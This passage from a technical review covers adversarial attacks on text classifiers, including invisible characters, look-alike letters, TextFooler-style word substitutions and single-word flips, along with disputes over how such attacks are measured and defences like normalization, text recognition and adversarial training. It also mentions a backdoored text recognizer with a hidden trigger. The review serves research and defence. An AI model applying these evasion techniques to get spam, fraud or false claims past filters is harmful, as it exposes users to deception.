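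An attacker can also hide the evidence instead of the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz (*Fact-Saboteurs*, 2022) made hidden changes to the Wikipedia sentences that a fact-checking system compares with a claim. Readers can still find the evidence, but the system tends to miss it and answer that there is not enough information.

### What has been fixed since

These experiments are old, and the companies have known about the problem since 2021, because Pajola and Conti informed all four before publishing. Google had returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life" and none for the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added. In *Boosting Big Brother*, a later joint study, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues still manipulated results on both Google and Bing with hidden changes.

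In the most recent test of classifiers, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied text-message spam. They first checked which changes survive delivery by sending ten messages of each type from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone. Look-alikes and invisible characters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the characters that control display order, so reordering isn't a practical threat in text messages. Deletions have a similar weakness, since most programs drop deleted text when someone copies it.

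They then altered several hundred spam messages and measured the percentage that each filter still caught.

| Filter | Original | One inserted letter per keyword | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on recent spam | 99.0 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 41.3 |
| A public RoBERTa spam filter | 99.7 | 86.0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Linear model that counts words | 76.8 | 16.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
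| Three phone apps | 78.5–89.6 | 62.7–68.4 | 42.6–46.3 | 40.4–42.7 |

BERT withstands inserted letters and invisible characters but misses most of the spam that contains look-alike characters. The word-counting model scores the same on both hidden changes, presumably because any disguised word is missing from its list. The RoBERTa filter's starting figure looks too high, since it caught only 68.2% of unaltered spam in a larger test in the same study, but a fall from 68.2% to 17.6% would still be steep. The visible changes were limited to one character per keyword, while the hidden ones may have altered more.

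So commercial products still had this weakness in 2026. These products are different from the services that Pajola and Conti tested, which may have improved. Salman and colleagues told the developers about the results six months before publication and received no reply.

Large generative models do better with common look-alike characters. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), the most popular chat models often read a look-alike as the original. They still fail on some less common ones, including a version of the digit "7" that people read easily.

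### Undoing the change before classification

Hidden changes to a text cause the classifier failures that are easiest to repair. The disguised text has lost no information, and a program can restore it to what appears on screen without interpreting it. Correcting a typo requires guessing which word the writer intended, and undoing a synonym swap is harder still because the new word is as valid as the old one.

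The repair also gives a guarantee. Let $n$ be a program that cleans a text before the classifier $f$ receives it. If the original $x$ and the disguised version $x'$ come out the same, then

$$n(x') = n(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(n(x')) = f(n(x)).$$

The classifier then gives the same answer to both, no matter how long the attacker searched or which classifier is used. Retraining doesn't guarantee this. When Salman and colleagues retrained BERT on messages with inserted letters and invisible characters, the share of look-alike spam it caught rose from 41.3% to 79.7%, so about a fifth still got through. However, $n$ guarantees the same answer only for the characters it handles, and each way of building it has gaps and side effects.

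Pajola and Conti found that deleting invisible characters restored the free sentiment tool's original scores. Deletion alone is not enough for the other hidden changes. Deleting a backspace leaves the extra letter in "haxte", and deleting the characters that set display order leaves the letters in the wrong order. The program has to apply the backspaces and reordering, as a screen would, before deleting those characters.

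Some invisible characters are also needed to display text correctly. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, shows that the emoji of a woman juggling, with a medium skin tone, consists of five characters: a juggler, a skin tone, a zero-width joiner, a female sign and a character that requests the colour version. Without the joiner, the emoji splits into a juggler and a separate female sign. Many ordinary Persian words contain a related character, the zero-width non-joiner. A filter can avoid most of this damage by deleting such characters only between Latin letters, where English doesn't use them.

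**Unicode normalization.** Unicode defines which characters are equivalent, and normalization converts them to one form. The stricter version merges different encodings of the same character, such as "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent. The broader version also turns decorative letters into plain ones, which helps because many people use them for style on social media, but it changes "10²" into "102". Neither version turns the Cyrillic "а" into the look-alike Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters. Normalization alone therefore doesn't stop the look-alikes that defeated the detectors and spam filters.

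The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of characters that people may confuse, and a filter can use it to replace look-alikes with standard letters. The list is incomplete. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020) report in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* that it under-represents Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. They trained an image network to compare the shapes of 116,294 characters, and it predicted 8,452 look-alikes that the list lacks. A check of a random sample suggested that some are real. The gap probably matters less for a filter that handles only English, which needs the look-alikes of just a few dozen letters and digits.

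A map that replaces look-alike characters with Latin letters can corrupt multilingual text. The Russian word "сор" (litter) consists entirely of letters that look Latin, so the map would turn it into the English "cop". Applying the map only to words that mix scripts leaves Russian words intact, but it misses words written entirely in look-alikes. Treating every look-alike as a sign of spam would also flag innocent users. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), for example, studies look-alikes as a way for writers to hide their style from authorship analysis.

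One defense is to render the text as an image, run text recognition on it and classify the result. This handles all four kinds of change at once and needs no list of characters. Boucher and colleagues tried it on an English-to-French translation model, using 500 altered sentences for each kind of change. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. But recognition errors lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%. A classifier may lose less accuracy, since a few misread letters often leave its answer unchanged.

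Text recognition is slower than a character filter, and most recognizers support only a small part of Unicode, so they may misread or drop emoji and less common scripts. The recognizer can also be attacked. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a tampered recognizer that adds invisible characters to its output when an image contains a hidden trigger, so it makes sense to delete such characters after recognition as well.

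Text for an English-only classifier can be cleaned with little computation by carrying out deletions and reorderings, deleting invisible characters between Latin letters, normalizing, and mapping look-alikes in words that mix scripts. The training text should go through the same steps so that it matches what the classifier will later receive. These steps don't undo swaps within the ordinary alphabet, such as a capital "I" for a small "l", which a fraudulent copy of the PayPal website used in its address in 2000. Both letters are common in English, so reversing the swap requires working out the intended word, as with a typo.

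## How do word-substitution attacks work, and do they preserve meaning?

A word-substitution attack replaces words with other correctly spelled words until the classifier's output changes. The new words can also change the text's correct label, which an invisible character does not do. Researchers often report success rates above 80% for these attacks but disagree about how many of the successes should count.

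### TextFooler on one sentence

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs the classifier's probabilities. Most later studies compare their results with it. One of the paper's examples starts from a sentence in a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target in this example was a small recurrent network, but the steps are the same for BERT.

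TextFooler first ranks the words by how far deleting each one lowers the probability of the current answer. For a word $w_i$ in a text $x$ with label $y$, the score is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x \setminus w_i),$$

where $F_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $y$, and $x \setminus w_i$ is the text without the word. If the deletion alone flips the answer, the score also includes the rise in the new answer's probability. The sentence has 12 words, so the ranking takes 12 queries and one more for the intact sentence. TextFooler then discards function words such as "the", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

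TextFooler next lists substitutes for the top-ranked word, say "contrived". It takes the word's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Ordinary word vectors often put "good" near "bad" because the two appear in similar sentences. Each substitute must also reach a minimum cosine similarity to the original word. Jin and colleagues give this minimum as 0.7, but two later studies of the attack list it as 0.5.

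TextFooler uses two filters to shorten the list of substitutes. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the sentence must stay similar enough after the swap. TextFooler checks this similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors.

TextFooler then sends the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them flips the answer, it returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that most lowers the probability of the original answer and moves on to the next word in the ranking. In this case it replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier then labeled the review positive. The search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier choice.

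Most readers would still take the new sentence as a complaint, but the complaint is a little milder than the original because "contrived" is a stock criticism of films and "engineered" is not.

In tests on 1,000 texts per dataset, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on film-review sentences, from 94.2% to 12.5% on news topics and from 89.4% to 4.0% on natural language inference. It replaced 17% to 22% of the words. Much of the drop came from the ranking step, which selects the words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, 80.8% and 59.2%.

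On a dataset of real and fake news articles, BERT still classified 19.3% correctly after the attack, its highest accuracy on any classification task. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake one as real, which is what someone spreading misinformation would need. Texts altered to fool one model also often failed to fool some others. Two older networks correctly classified about 85% of the long film reviews that had fooled BERT, but only 55% to 58% of the inference examples.

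### Other ways to find substitutes

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes its substitutes from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that groups words into sets of synonyms, and applies no similarity filter. Many words have several senses, so a WordNet synonym can match a different sense from the one used in the sentence.

BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to propose substitutes by guessing hidden words, as it did in pretraining. BERT-Attack considers the 48 best guesses for each position, and BAE considers 50. These words usually suit the grammar but may not mean the same as the original. For example, both "love" and "hate" fit in "I ___ this so much!" The two attacks differ mainly in their similarity thresholds, which are 0.2 for BERT-Attack and 0.936 for BAE. BERT-Attack can replace up to 40% of the words.

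Newer attacks mostly keep the rank-and-replace scheme but change how the words are ranked or replaced. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), a large language model proposes the substitutes, and people and GPT-4 rated the resulting examples higher than those from earlier attacks. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate language model to pick the important words, so the attacker no longer has to query the target model once for every word. It also makes several substitutions in parallel and runs up to 20 times faster than earlier attacks.

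Word-substitution attacks must trade off speed, success rate and how inconspicuous their changes are. In *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated eight earlier attacks on all three measures and proposed new methods with better trade-offs. Recent attacks still often succeed more than 90% of the time against current encoders, according to Tuck and Verma (2026) in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*.

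### One word can be enough

Many successful attacks change only one word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, an MIT-led study (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues counted these attacks against BERT. One-word changes made up 17% of TextFooler's successes on news stories, which average 43 words, and 49% on film-review sentences. The same words kept recurring. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made BERT label business stories as technology.

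Xu and colleagues therefore measured how much damage each word can do. They define the flip capability $\kappa(w)$ as the share of correctly classified texts whose answer changes when $w$ replaces some word in the text. A classifier's robustness to single-word changes is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. Trying every word in every position took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news classifier and 115 for the film-review classifier. The resulting values of $\rho$ were 90.9% and 83.8%, so an average word could flip about 9% of the news stories and 16% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words could flip as many as 38.7% and 49.4%.

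An MIT news article, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), instead attributes almost half of all reversals in some applications to that 0.1% of words. This can't be right for these two datasets if a reversal means one word flipping one text. The average word flips at least 9% of texts, so even if every word in that 0.1% flipped every text, together they would account for only about 1% of all reversals.

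A word with a high $\kappa$ doesn't necessarily make good adversarial examples, since $\kappa$ doesn't measure whether the new text is fluent or keeps its meaning. On film reviews, the ten most powerful words were mostly negative ones such as "never", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. On news, seven of the ten were about technology, and "Linux" alone could flip the classification of 49% of the stories. Replacing one word of a football report with "Linux" doesn't turn it into technology news, so here the classifier is clearly wrong.

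To attack a text, Xu and colleagues tried the 50 most powerful of these words in every position. Among the versions that changed the classifier's label, they chose the one with the best combination of fluency and similarity to the original. They counted an attack as successful only if the sentence similarity was above 0.8. By this measure, the attack fooled BERT on 82.7% of news stories and 93.5% of film-review sentences, compared with 65.2% and 72.4% for TextFooler, which has no limit on how many words it can change. Finding the powerful words efficiently requires access to the classifier's gradients, but an insider could compute the list once and pass it to others, who would then need only the classifier's outputs.

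### The case that most attacks change the meaning

Jin and colleagues had two judges per task label 100 altered texts and their originals. The altered text got the same label as its original for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of inference examples. On a scale where 1 means "similar" and 0 "dissimilar", the altered texts averaged 0.91 and 0.86 respectively. Jin and colleagues also described some failures. In one, "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". In another, "a kid is running" became "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a premise about a kid.

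In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser and colleagues came to a very different conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News, a set of news stories sorted into four topics, and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. The classifiers were 94.6% and 97.3% accurate on unaltered text, respectively. They then ran four attacks on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

Hauser and colleagues asked people to judge individual substitutions rather than whole texts. For each attack, crowd workers saw 100 pairs of short fragments with the changed word highlighted and rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five workers rated each pair. The researchers counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). The table gives their results.

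| Attack | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp | Average rating, 1–7 | Valid substitutions | Valid attacks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% | just under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity filter but the worst ratings. Replacing one word barely changes the vector of a whole sentence, so high sentence similarity is weak evidence that the replacement kept the original word's meaning. TextFooler and PWWS scored almost equally when workers saw the two words without context (3.88 and 3.83). PWWS's score fell much more than TextFooler's when workers saw the words in context, which is consistent with PWWS often picking a synonym for the wrong sense.

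The last column comes from a calculation. An attack is valid only if all its substitutions are. Let $q$ be the share of valid substitutions and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words. If substitutions are independent of each other, then

$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^i,$$

where $N$ is the largest number of words that the attack may change. For an attack that replaces three words, with a quarter of substitutions valid, the probability is $0.25^3$, or 1.6%. Averaging over attacks of different lengths gives the 1% to 4% in the table, and hence the study's conclusion that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

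### How well does that estimate hold up?

The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. Hauser and colleagues argue that the assumption makes their estimate too high, mainly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even when each change is acceptable alone. But valid substitutions could also cluster, for example in texts whose important words have many close synonyms. If they clustered perfectly, a quarter of three-word attacks would be valid instead of 1.6%. If longer and shorter attacks have equally good substitutions, the true share for TextFooler could therefore be anywhere up to about 24%, so at least about three quarters of its attacks would contain a substitution that changes the meaning.

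The estimate also depends on text length. Xu and colleagues found that 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks on film-review sentences change only one word. If 24% of substitutions are valid there too, the formula gives at least $0.49 \times 0.24$, or 12%. The 24% is itself uncertain, because with 100 ratings per attack, the true share could plausibly be from about 16% to 32%.

The rating threshold is harder to judge, because people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a trial run, many of the crowd workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues had to add a note explaining the task. They believe that earlier studies got high ratings by showing people two long texts that differ in only a few words, which people readily call similar. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* supports this explanation. When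 people were asked directly whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, their average rating was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to "not sure". One of the altered reviews changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

A more serious objection is that a classifier's answer should depend on a text's label, which can stay the same when the meaning changes. "The soup was cold" and "the bread was stale" mean different things, but both are complaints. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest human study of these attacks, measured labels and meaning separately. Its 378 participants saw a selection from more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The altered reviews came from nine attacks on DistilBERT. The table gives the results for the four attacks that Hauser and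 colleagues tested.

| Text | Readers chose the correct label | Meaning preserved, 1–4 | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |

Readers recognized the sentiment of TextFooler's altered texts almost as often as that of the originals, although they thought the meaning had shifted. With BAE's texts they did little better than guessing, so many of the attacks counted as successes are texts with no clear label. The number of changed words had no effect on whether readers chose the correct label, but more changes lowered the meaning ratings. The multiplication in the formula may therefore be reasonable for meaning, but it would be wrong for labels.

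Studies of label preservation also disagree. Xu and colleagues asked workers whether an altered film-review sentence still belonged to its class, and only 69% of the answers for TextFooler were "agree". In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's examples correctly. Part of the gap comes from the answer options. Xu and colleagues offered "not sure", while Dyrmishi and colleagues made readers choose between positive and negative, so readers who guessed would be right about half the time. If 72% of readers could tell and the other 28% guessed, 86% would be correct, and 72% is close to the 69% Xu and colleagues found. This doesn't explain the results for CLARE, an attack that takes its substitutes from a masked language model. Its examples kept their label 83% of the time in one study and 55% in the other.

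### A defence that also serves as an argument

Hauser and colleagues' second reason for calling BERT robust is that a fairly simple defence stops most of the attacks. In the first part of the defence, they add altered copies of the training texts to the training data. To make each copy, they use gradients to find the most important words, up to 40% of the text, and replace them with random neighbours from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses. They pick less similar neighbours more often, as the attacks do.

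The second part runs during classification. It makes eight versions of the incoming text, each with 40% of its words randomly swapped for neighbours, and adds up the classifier's scores for all eight. An adversarial text depends on a few carefully chosen words, and the random swaps are likely to remove some of them.

The augmented training alone lowered TextFooler's success from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. With the second part added, its success fell to 3.9% and 4.4%, while clean accuracy dropped by about 0.7 points. But these last two success rates come from texts that TextFooler prepared against the classifier without the random swaps. A real attacker would query the whole system and look for texts that survive the swapping. Hauser and colleagues leave that test to future work, so the figures below 5% apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

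The defence's success also does little to show that the attacked texts were invalid. The defence restores the original labels, and if the texts had truly lost their meaning, there would be no reason to consider those labels correct. Its success fits better with the finding that labels often survive, and with the classifier having a real weakness that can be partly corrected.

The study's word-frequency data show that this weakness involves rare words. The median word that TextFooler removed from AG News stories occurred 736 times in the training data, while the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. Only 25% of the inserted words had their highest relative frequency in the correct class, compared with 67% of the words they replaced. Fine-tuning gives a classifier little evidence about rare words, and what it does learn may link them to the wrong topic.

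### Why studies of the same model disagree

TextFooler's reported success rate against BERT ranges from 5% to 93%, mostly because the rules for what counts as a success differ. The table lists the results from the loosest rule to the strictest.

| Study and rule | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, original attack | 87% | 93% |
| Hauser and colleagues, same attack | 85% | 90% |
| Xu and colleagues, final similarity above 0.8 | 65% | – |
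| Hauser and colleagues, each version at least 0.88 similar to the original text | 25% | 49% |
| Hauser and colleagues, at least 0.90 for the text and 0.80 for each word | 8% | 11% |
| *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, at least 0.98 for the text and 0.90 for each word, plus a grammar check | – | 5% |

The fall from 85% to 25% on AG News comes from changing one comparison in TextFooler. The program is supposed to keep sentence similarity above about 0.88, but after each swap it compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues compared each new text with the original and kept the same thresholds, most of the successful attacks disappeared.

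Looser rules can also make an attack's search method look better than it is. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of an older attack based on a genetic algorithm because TextFooler accepted less similar words. When *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* ran both searches under the same rules, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% under loose rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones), although it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

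Programs with the same name may run different attacks. BERT-Attack considers up to 48 replacements for each word piece, so a word of four pieces can have $48^4$, or 5.3 million, combinations. Tuck and Verma found this too slow and used a version that swaps whole words instead.

Some disagreements between studies come from weak experiments. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that TextFooler succeeded against BERT 93.75% of the time, while BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa, whose resilience they describe as exceptional. But before the attack, their BERT classified only 48 of 100 film-review texts correctly, which is no better than guessing between the two classes. A properly fine-tuned BERT gets more than 90% of such texts right. The classification layer may never have been trained, and attacking such a model doesn't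 show how well fine-tuned classifiers withstand attacks.

The 0% attack success rate for RoBERTa rests on only seven attempts. RoBERTa got 13 of the 20 test texts wrong without any attack, and the attack failed on the other seven. Seven failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. The paper also gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 35% in one table and 20% in another, and describes its task as question answering, while BERT's was sentiment. The attack success rate means little when clean accuracy is this low, because a model that gives every text the same answer would also score 0%. In larger experiments, Tuck and Verma used TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a character-level attack to collect thousands of texts that fooled RoBERTa.

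### What survives the criticism

Even under the strictest rules, in the last row of the table, the attacks in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of texts across five datasets, down from between 85% and 95%. People now agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning, with ratings around 4 out of 5. In one example, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but wrongly switched to positive when "film" became "films", which doesn't change the review's verdict.

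That 5% to 15% figure probably underestimates how often a valid attack exists. Hauser and colleagues found that people accept many substitutions whose similarity scores fall below such strict thresholds, so the filter discards good examples along with bad ones. The figure also covers only synonym swaps found by a greedy search. Looser filters let too many bad examples through. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023) reports that four common substitution methods produce many ungrammatical or meaning-changing words, and that the usual automatic checks miss a large share of them.

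BERT looks much less robust if an attack only has to preserve the label. Workers agreed that the single-word attack by Xu and colleagues did so in 87% of news stories and 93% of film-review sentences. Multiplying these figures by the attack's success rates suggests that it finds a label-preserving error for about 72% of the news stories and 87% of the reviews that BERT classifies correctly. This estimate is rough because it rests on 100 examples per dataset, with two workers each. All the examples came from texts on which TextFooler and CLARE had also succeeded, and such texts may be unusually easy to alter. Even if the true figures were half as large, BERT could be called robust only against attacks that must preserve the full meaning.

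What a word substitution must preserve depends on the attacker's goal. Someone posting a fake positive review can change details as long as the review stays positive. A spammer must keep the link and the offer. Someone spreading a false claim must preserve the claim itself, which leaves fewer words to replace.

Readers in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected that a computer was behind 60% of the altered texts, which is a further problem for attackers whose texts people will read. Software can also detect the changes. When Tuck and Verma hid words one at a time, the vectors of attacked texts shifted about 1.9 times as much as those of unaltered texts. A detector trained on this signal separated TextFooler's texts from unaltered ones with 86% to 92% accuracy, and BERT-Attack's with 76% to 87%. Neither result covers attackers who adjust their texts to avoid suspicion. At those accuracies,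 a filter that handles mostly unaltered text would also raise many false alarms.

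## How much robustness does training on noisy or adversarial text give?

The simplest way to prepare a classifier for noisy text is to train it on noisy text. Noise augmentation adds random errors to some training examples and keeps their labels, so "I haet this so much!" is still labeled negative. The loss then rises whenever a typo changes the network's prediction, which pushes the network to classify clean and noisy versions of a text the same way. The method needs no new labels, and corrupting the text takes almost no computation.

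### What noise augmentation gains

Tao and colleagues report that noise augmentation improves accuracy under noise by up to 19 percentage points in a generative model rather than an encoder. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to classify news stories by topic and film-review sentences by sentiment. They trained each model once on clean text and once with character noise in some of the inputs. The table gives accuracy in percent at different rates of character noise in the test text.

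| Model and task | Training text | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, film reviews | clean | 91 | 88 | 83 | 71 | 55 |
| 7 billion, film reviews | noisy | 91 | 89 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| 7 billion, news | clean | 76 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 61 |
| 7 billion, news | noisy | 72 | 73 | 73 | 71 | 66 |
| 1.5 billion, film reviews | clean | 90 | 85 | 79 | 71 | 57 |
| 1.5 billion, film reviews | noisy | 87 | 83 | 77 | 68 | 62 |
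| 1.5 billion, news | clean | 67 | 68 | 67 | 62 | 46 |
| 1.5 billion, news | noisy | 68 | 65 | 69 | 67 | 59 |

At 30% noise, augmentation helped in all four cases, by 5 to 19 points. At 5%, it helped in only one case, by a single point, and made results 2 to 5 points worse in the other three. A character noise rate of 5% misspells about 23% of five-letter words, roughly the error rate of the noisiest natural writing that Náplava and colleagues measured. On these tasks, augmentation therefore helped mainly on text much noisier than people usually write. The paper describes clean accuracy as preserved, but it fell by 3 and 4 points in two of the four cases.

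These results may not carry over to fine-tuned encoders. Both models scored far below the roughly 94% that a fine-tuned BERT reaches on news topics, so they may have been trained too briefly to show how augmentation affects a good classifier.

The same study also tested noisy training on an encoder, though for sentence similarity instead of classification. Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT to turn sentences into vectors. They trained one only on pairs of matching clean sentences. For the other, they replaced half of those pairs with a clean sentence and a misspelled copy of it. At 10% character noise, the first copy kept 52% of its score on clean text and the second kept 59%. CANINE, the encoder that takes single characters as input, kept 70% without any noisy training, so character input helped more than noisy training did.

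Training on noisy text works poorly when it starts only after a model has already been trained. When the researchers tried this, the model's task accuracy fell to nearly zero. A learning rate ten times smaller prevented the drop but gained only 5 to 8 points on film reviews.

### Noise that the training text did not contain

In the BERT experiment, training on character noise helped only with character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise worked at least as well against character noise and also kept the model's tolerance of missing words. A mixture therefore seems the safer choice, since developers rarely know exactly which errors a classifier's input will contain.

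The generative models behaved differently. Tao and colleagues measured how far 10% character noise shifted the models' next-word probabilities, on a scale where 0 means no shift. Training on character noise reduced the average shift from 0.30 to 0.17, and so did training on missing words. One possible reason is that part of the gain came from the additional training itself rather than the noise. The comparison appears to be with models that had no additional training, so it can't rule this out.

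Salman and colleagues' retrained spam filter falls between the two. It improved on spam containing look-alike letters it had not trained on, but still missed a fifth of that spam.

Developers can also augment training data with attacked texts instead of random noise. They run an attack on a normally trained classifier, add the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and train again. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this for DeBERTa with DeepWordBug, which misspells the words that matter most to the classifier. The table shows accuracy in percent under DeepWordBug and under TextFooler, an attack not used in training.

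| Task | DeepWordBug, before | DeepWordBug, after | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20.1 | 37.4 | 17.8 | 22.4 |
| Emotions in tweets | 8.3 | 29.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| News topics | 46.2 | 56.4 | 31.6 | 33.9 |

Accuracy rose by 10 to 21 points under the attack used in training and by at most 5 under TextFooler. Training on misspelled words evidently does little to protect a classifier against unusual synonyms. Hauser and colleagues' augmentation worked much better against TextFooler, but it took its replacement words from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses.

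### Correcting the text first

Another option is to run a spelling or grammar corrector on the input and leave the classifier unchanged. Tao and colleagues expect this to help most where noise breaks tokens, as typos and scanning errors do, but they did not measure the effect.

Their BERT result still allows a rough estimate of how good a corrector has to be to match noise augmentation. If each misspelled word multiplies the score by the same factor, as the exponential curve for missing words implies, then keeping 52% of the score corresponds to total damage of $-\ln 0.52 = 0.65$, and keeping 59% to $-\ln 0.59 = 0.53$, about a fifth less. A corrector would therefore match noise augmentation if it restored one misspelled word in five and left the others unchanged. Correctors probably do better than that on ordinary typos, although random character replacements are harder to undo than keyboard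 slips.

Correction therefore seems better when the errors are mostly typos in common words and the classifier is expensive to retrain. It helps little when the error is itself a word, such as "form" for "from", and it can't restore a missing word. It can also do harm by changing a harmless unfamiliar name or slang term into a misleading common word. In spam filtering, it may remove useful evidence, since "fr3e" is more suspicious than "free". A classifier trained on noisy text still receives the original spelling. A developer can also combine the two methods by running the training text through the same corrector, so that the classifier learns to handle the corrector's mistakes.

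### Training against the worst case

Noise augmentation trains on typical errors, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change at every step and trains on it. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(x', y; \theta) \right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $L$ is the loss and $S(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of the text $x$. The inner part finds the permitted version with the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the network to lower that loss, averaged over the training examples.

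The method comes from image recognition, where the inner search is fairly easy. An image is a grid of numbers, and the gradient shows how to shift each number slightly to raise the loss. A word can't be changed slightly in this way, so the program has to try whole replacements, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

A greedy attack needs less computation, but still too much. TextFooler needs about 90 queries per text against an undefended BERT. SST-2, a common set of film-review sentences, has 6,920 training examples in the version that Wang and Lin used, so attacking each example once would take more than 600,000 queries. The attacks would also have to be repeated throughout training, because each update to the network changes which texts fool it. Most developers who train on attacked texts avoid this by running the attack once, beforehand, as in the DeepWordBug experiment,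 so the network learns to resist attacks on an older version of itself.

### Shifting the vectors instead of the words

Most adversarial training for text avoids the search by shifting the token vectors slightly. Let $e$ be the vectors of a text and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. For a small shift $\delta$,

$$L(e+\delta) \approx L(e) + g \cdot \delta,$$

so the loss rises fastest when $\delta$ points along $g$. A random shift achieves almost nothing by comparison. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A 20-token sentence in BERT has 20 × 768 = 15,360 dimensions, so a random shift changes the loss by about 0.8% as much as the best shift of the same length, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it.

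Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version of this method. It starts from a small random shift and repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\!\left(\delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ shortens the shift if it has become longer than the permitted limit. The network then trains on the shifted vectors. In the benchmark by Wang and Lin, PGD took five steps of length 0.03 for each batch of examples. Every step requires a pass through the network in both directions, which makes training several times slower.

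FreeLB saves some of that computation by using the gradients from every step to update the network, whereas PGD uses only those from the last step. TAVAT limits the shift for each token separately and starts from shifts it has accumulated for the same token elsewhere in the training text.

Wang and Lin compared these methods with several that change only the loss or the probabilities. The table gives their results for BERT on SST-2, in percent. They measured training times on RoBERTa, relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

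| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 | 6.59 | 28.08 | 1 |
| PGD | 92.64 | 8.73 | 34.27 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.98 | 8.57 | 31.80 | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.64 | 10.71 | 34.32 | 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76 | 12.25 | 39.21 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21 | 15.54 | 39.37 | 1.2 |
| High training temperature | 91.71 | 41.63 | 50.85 | 1.1 |
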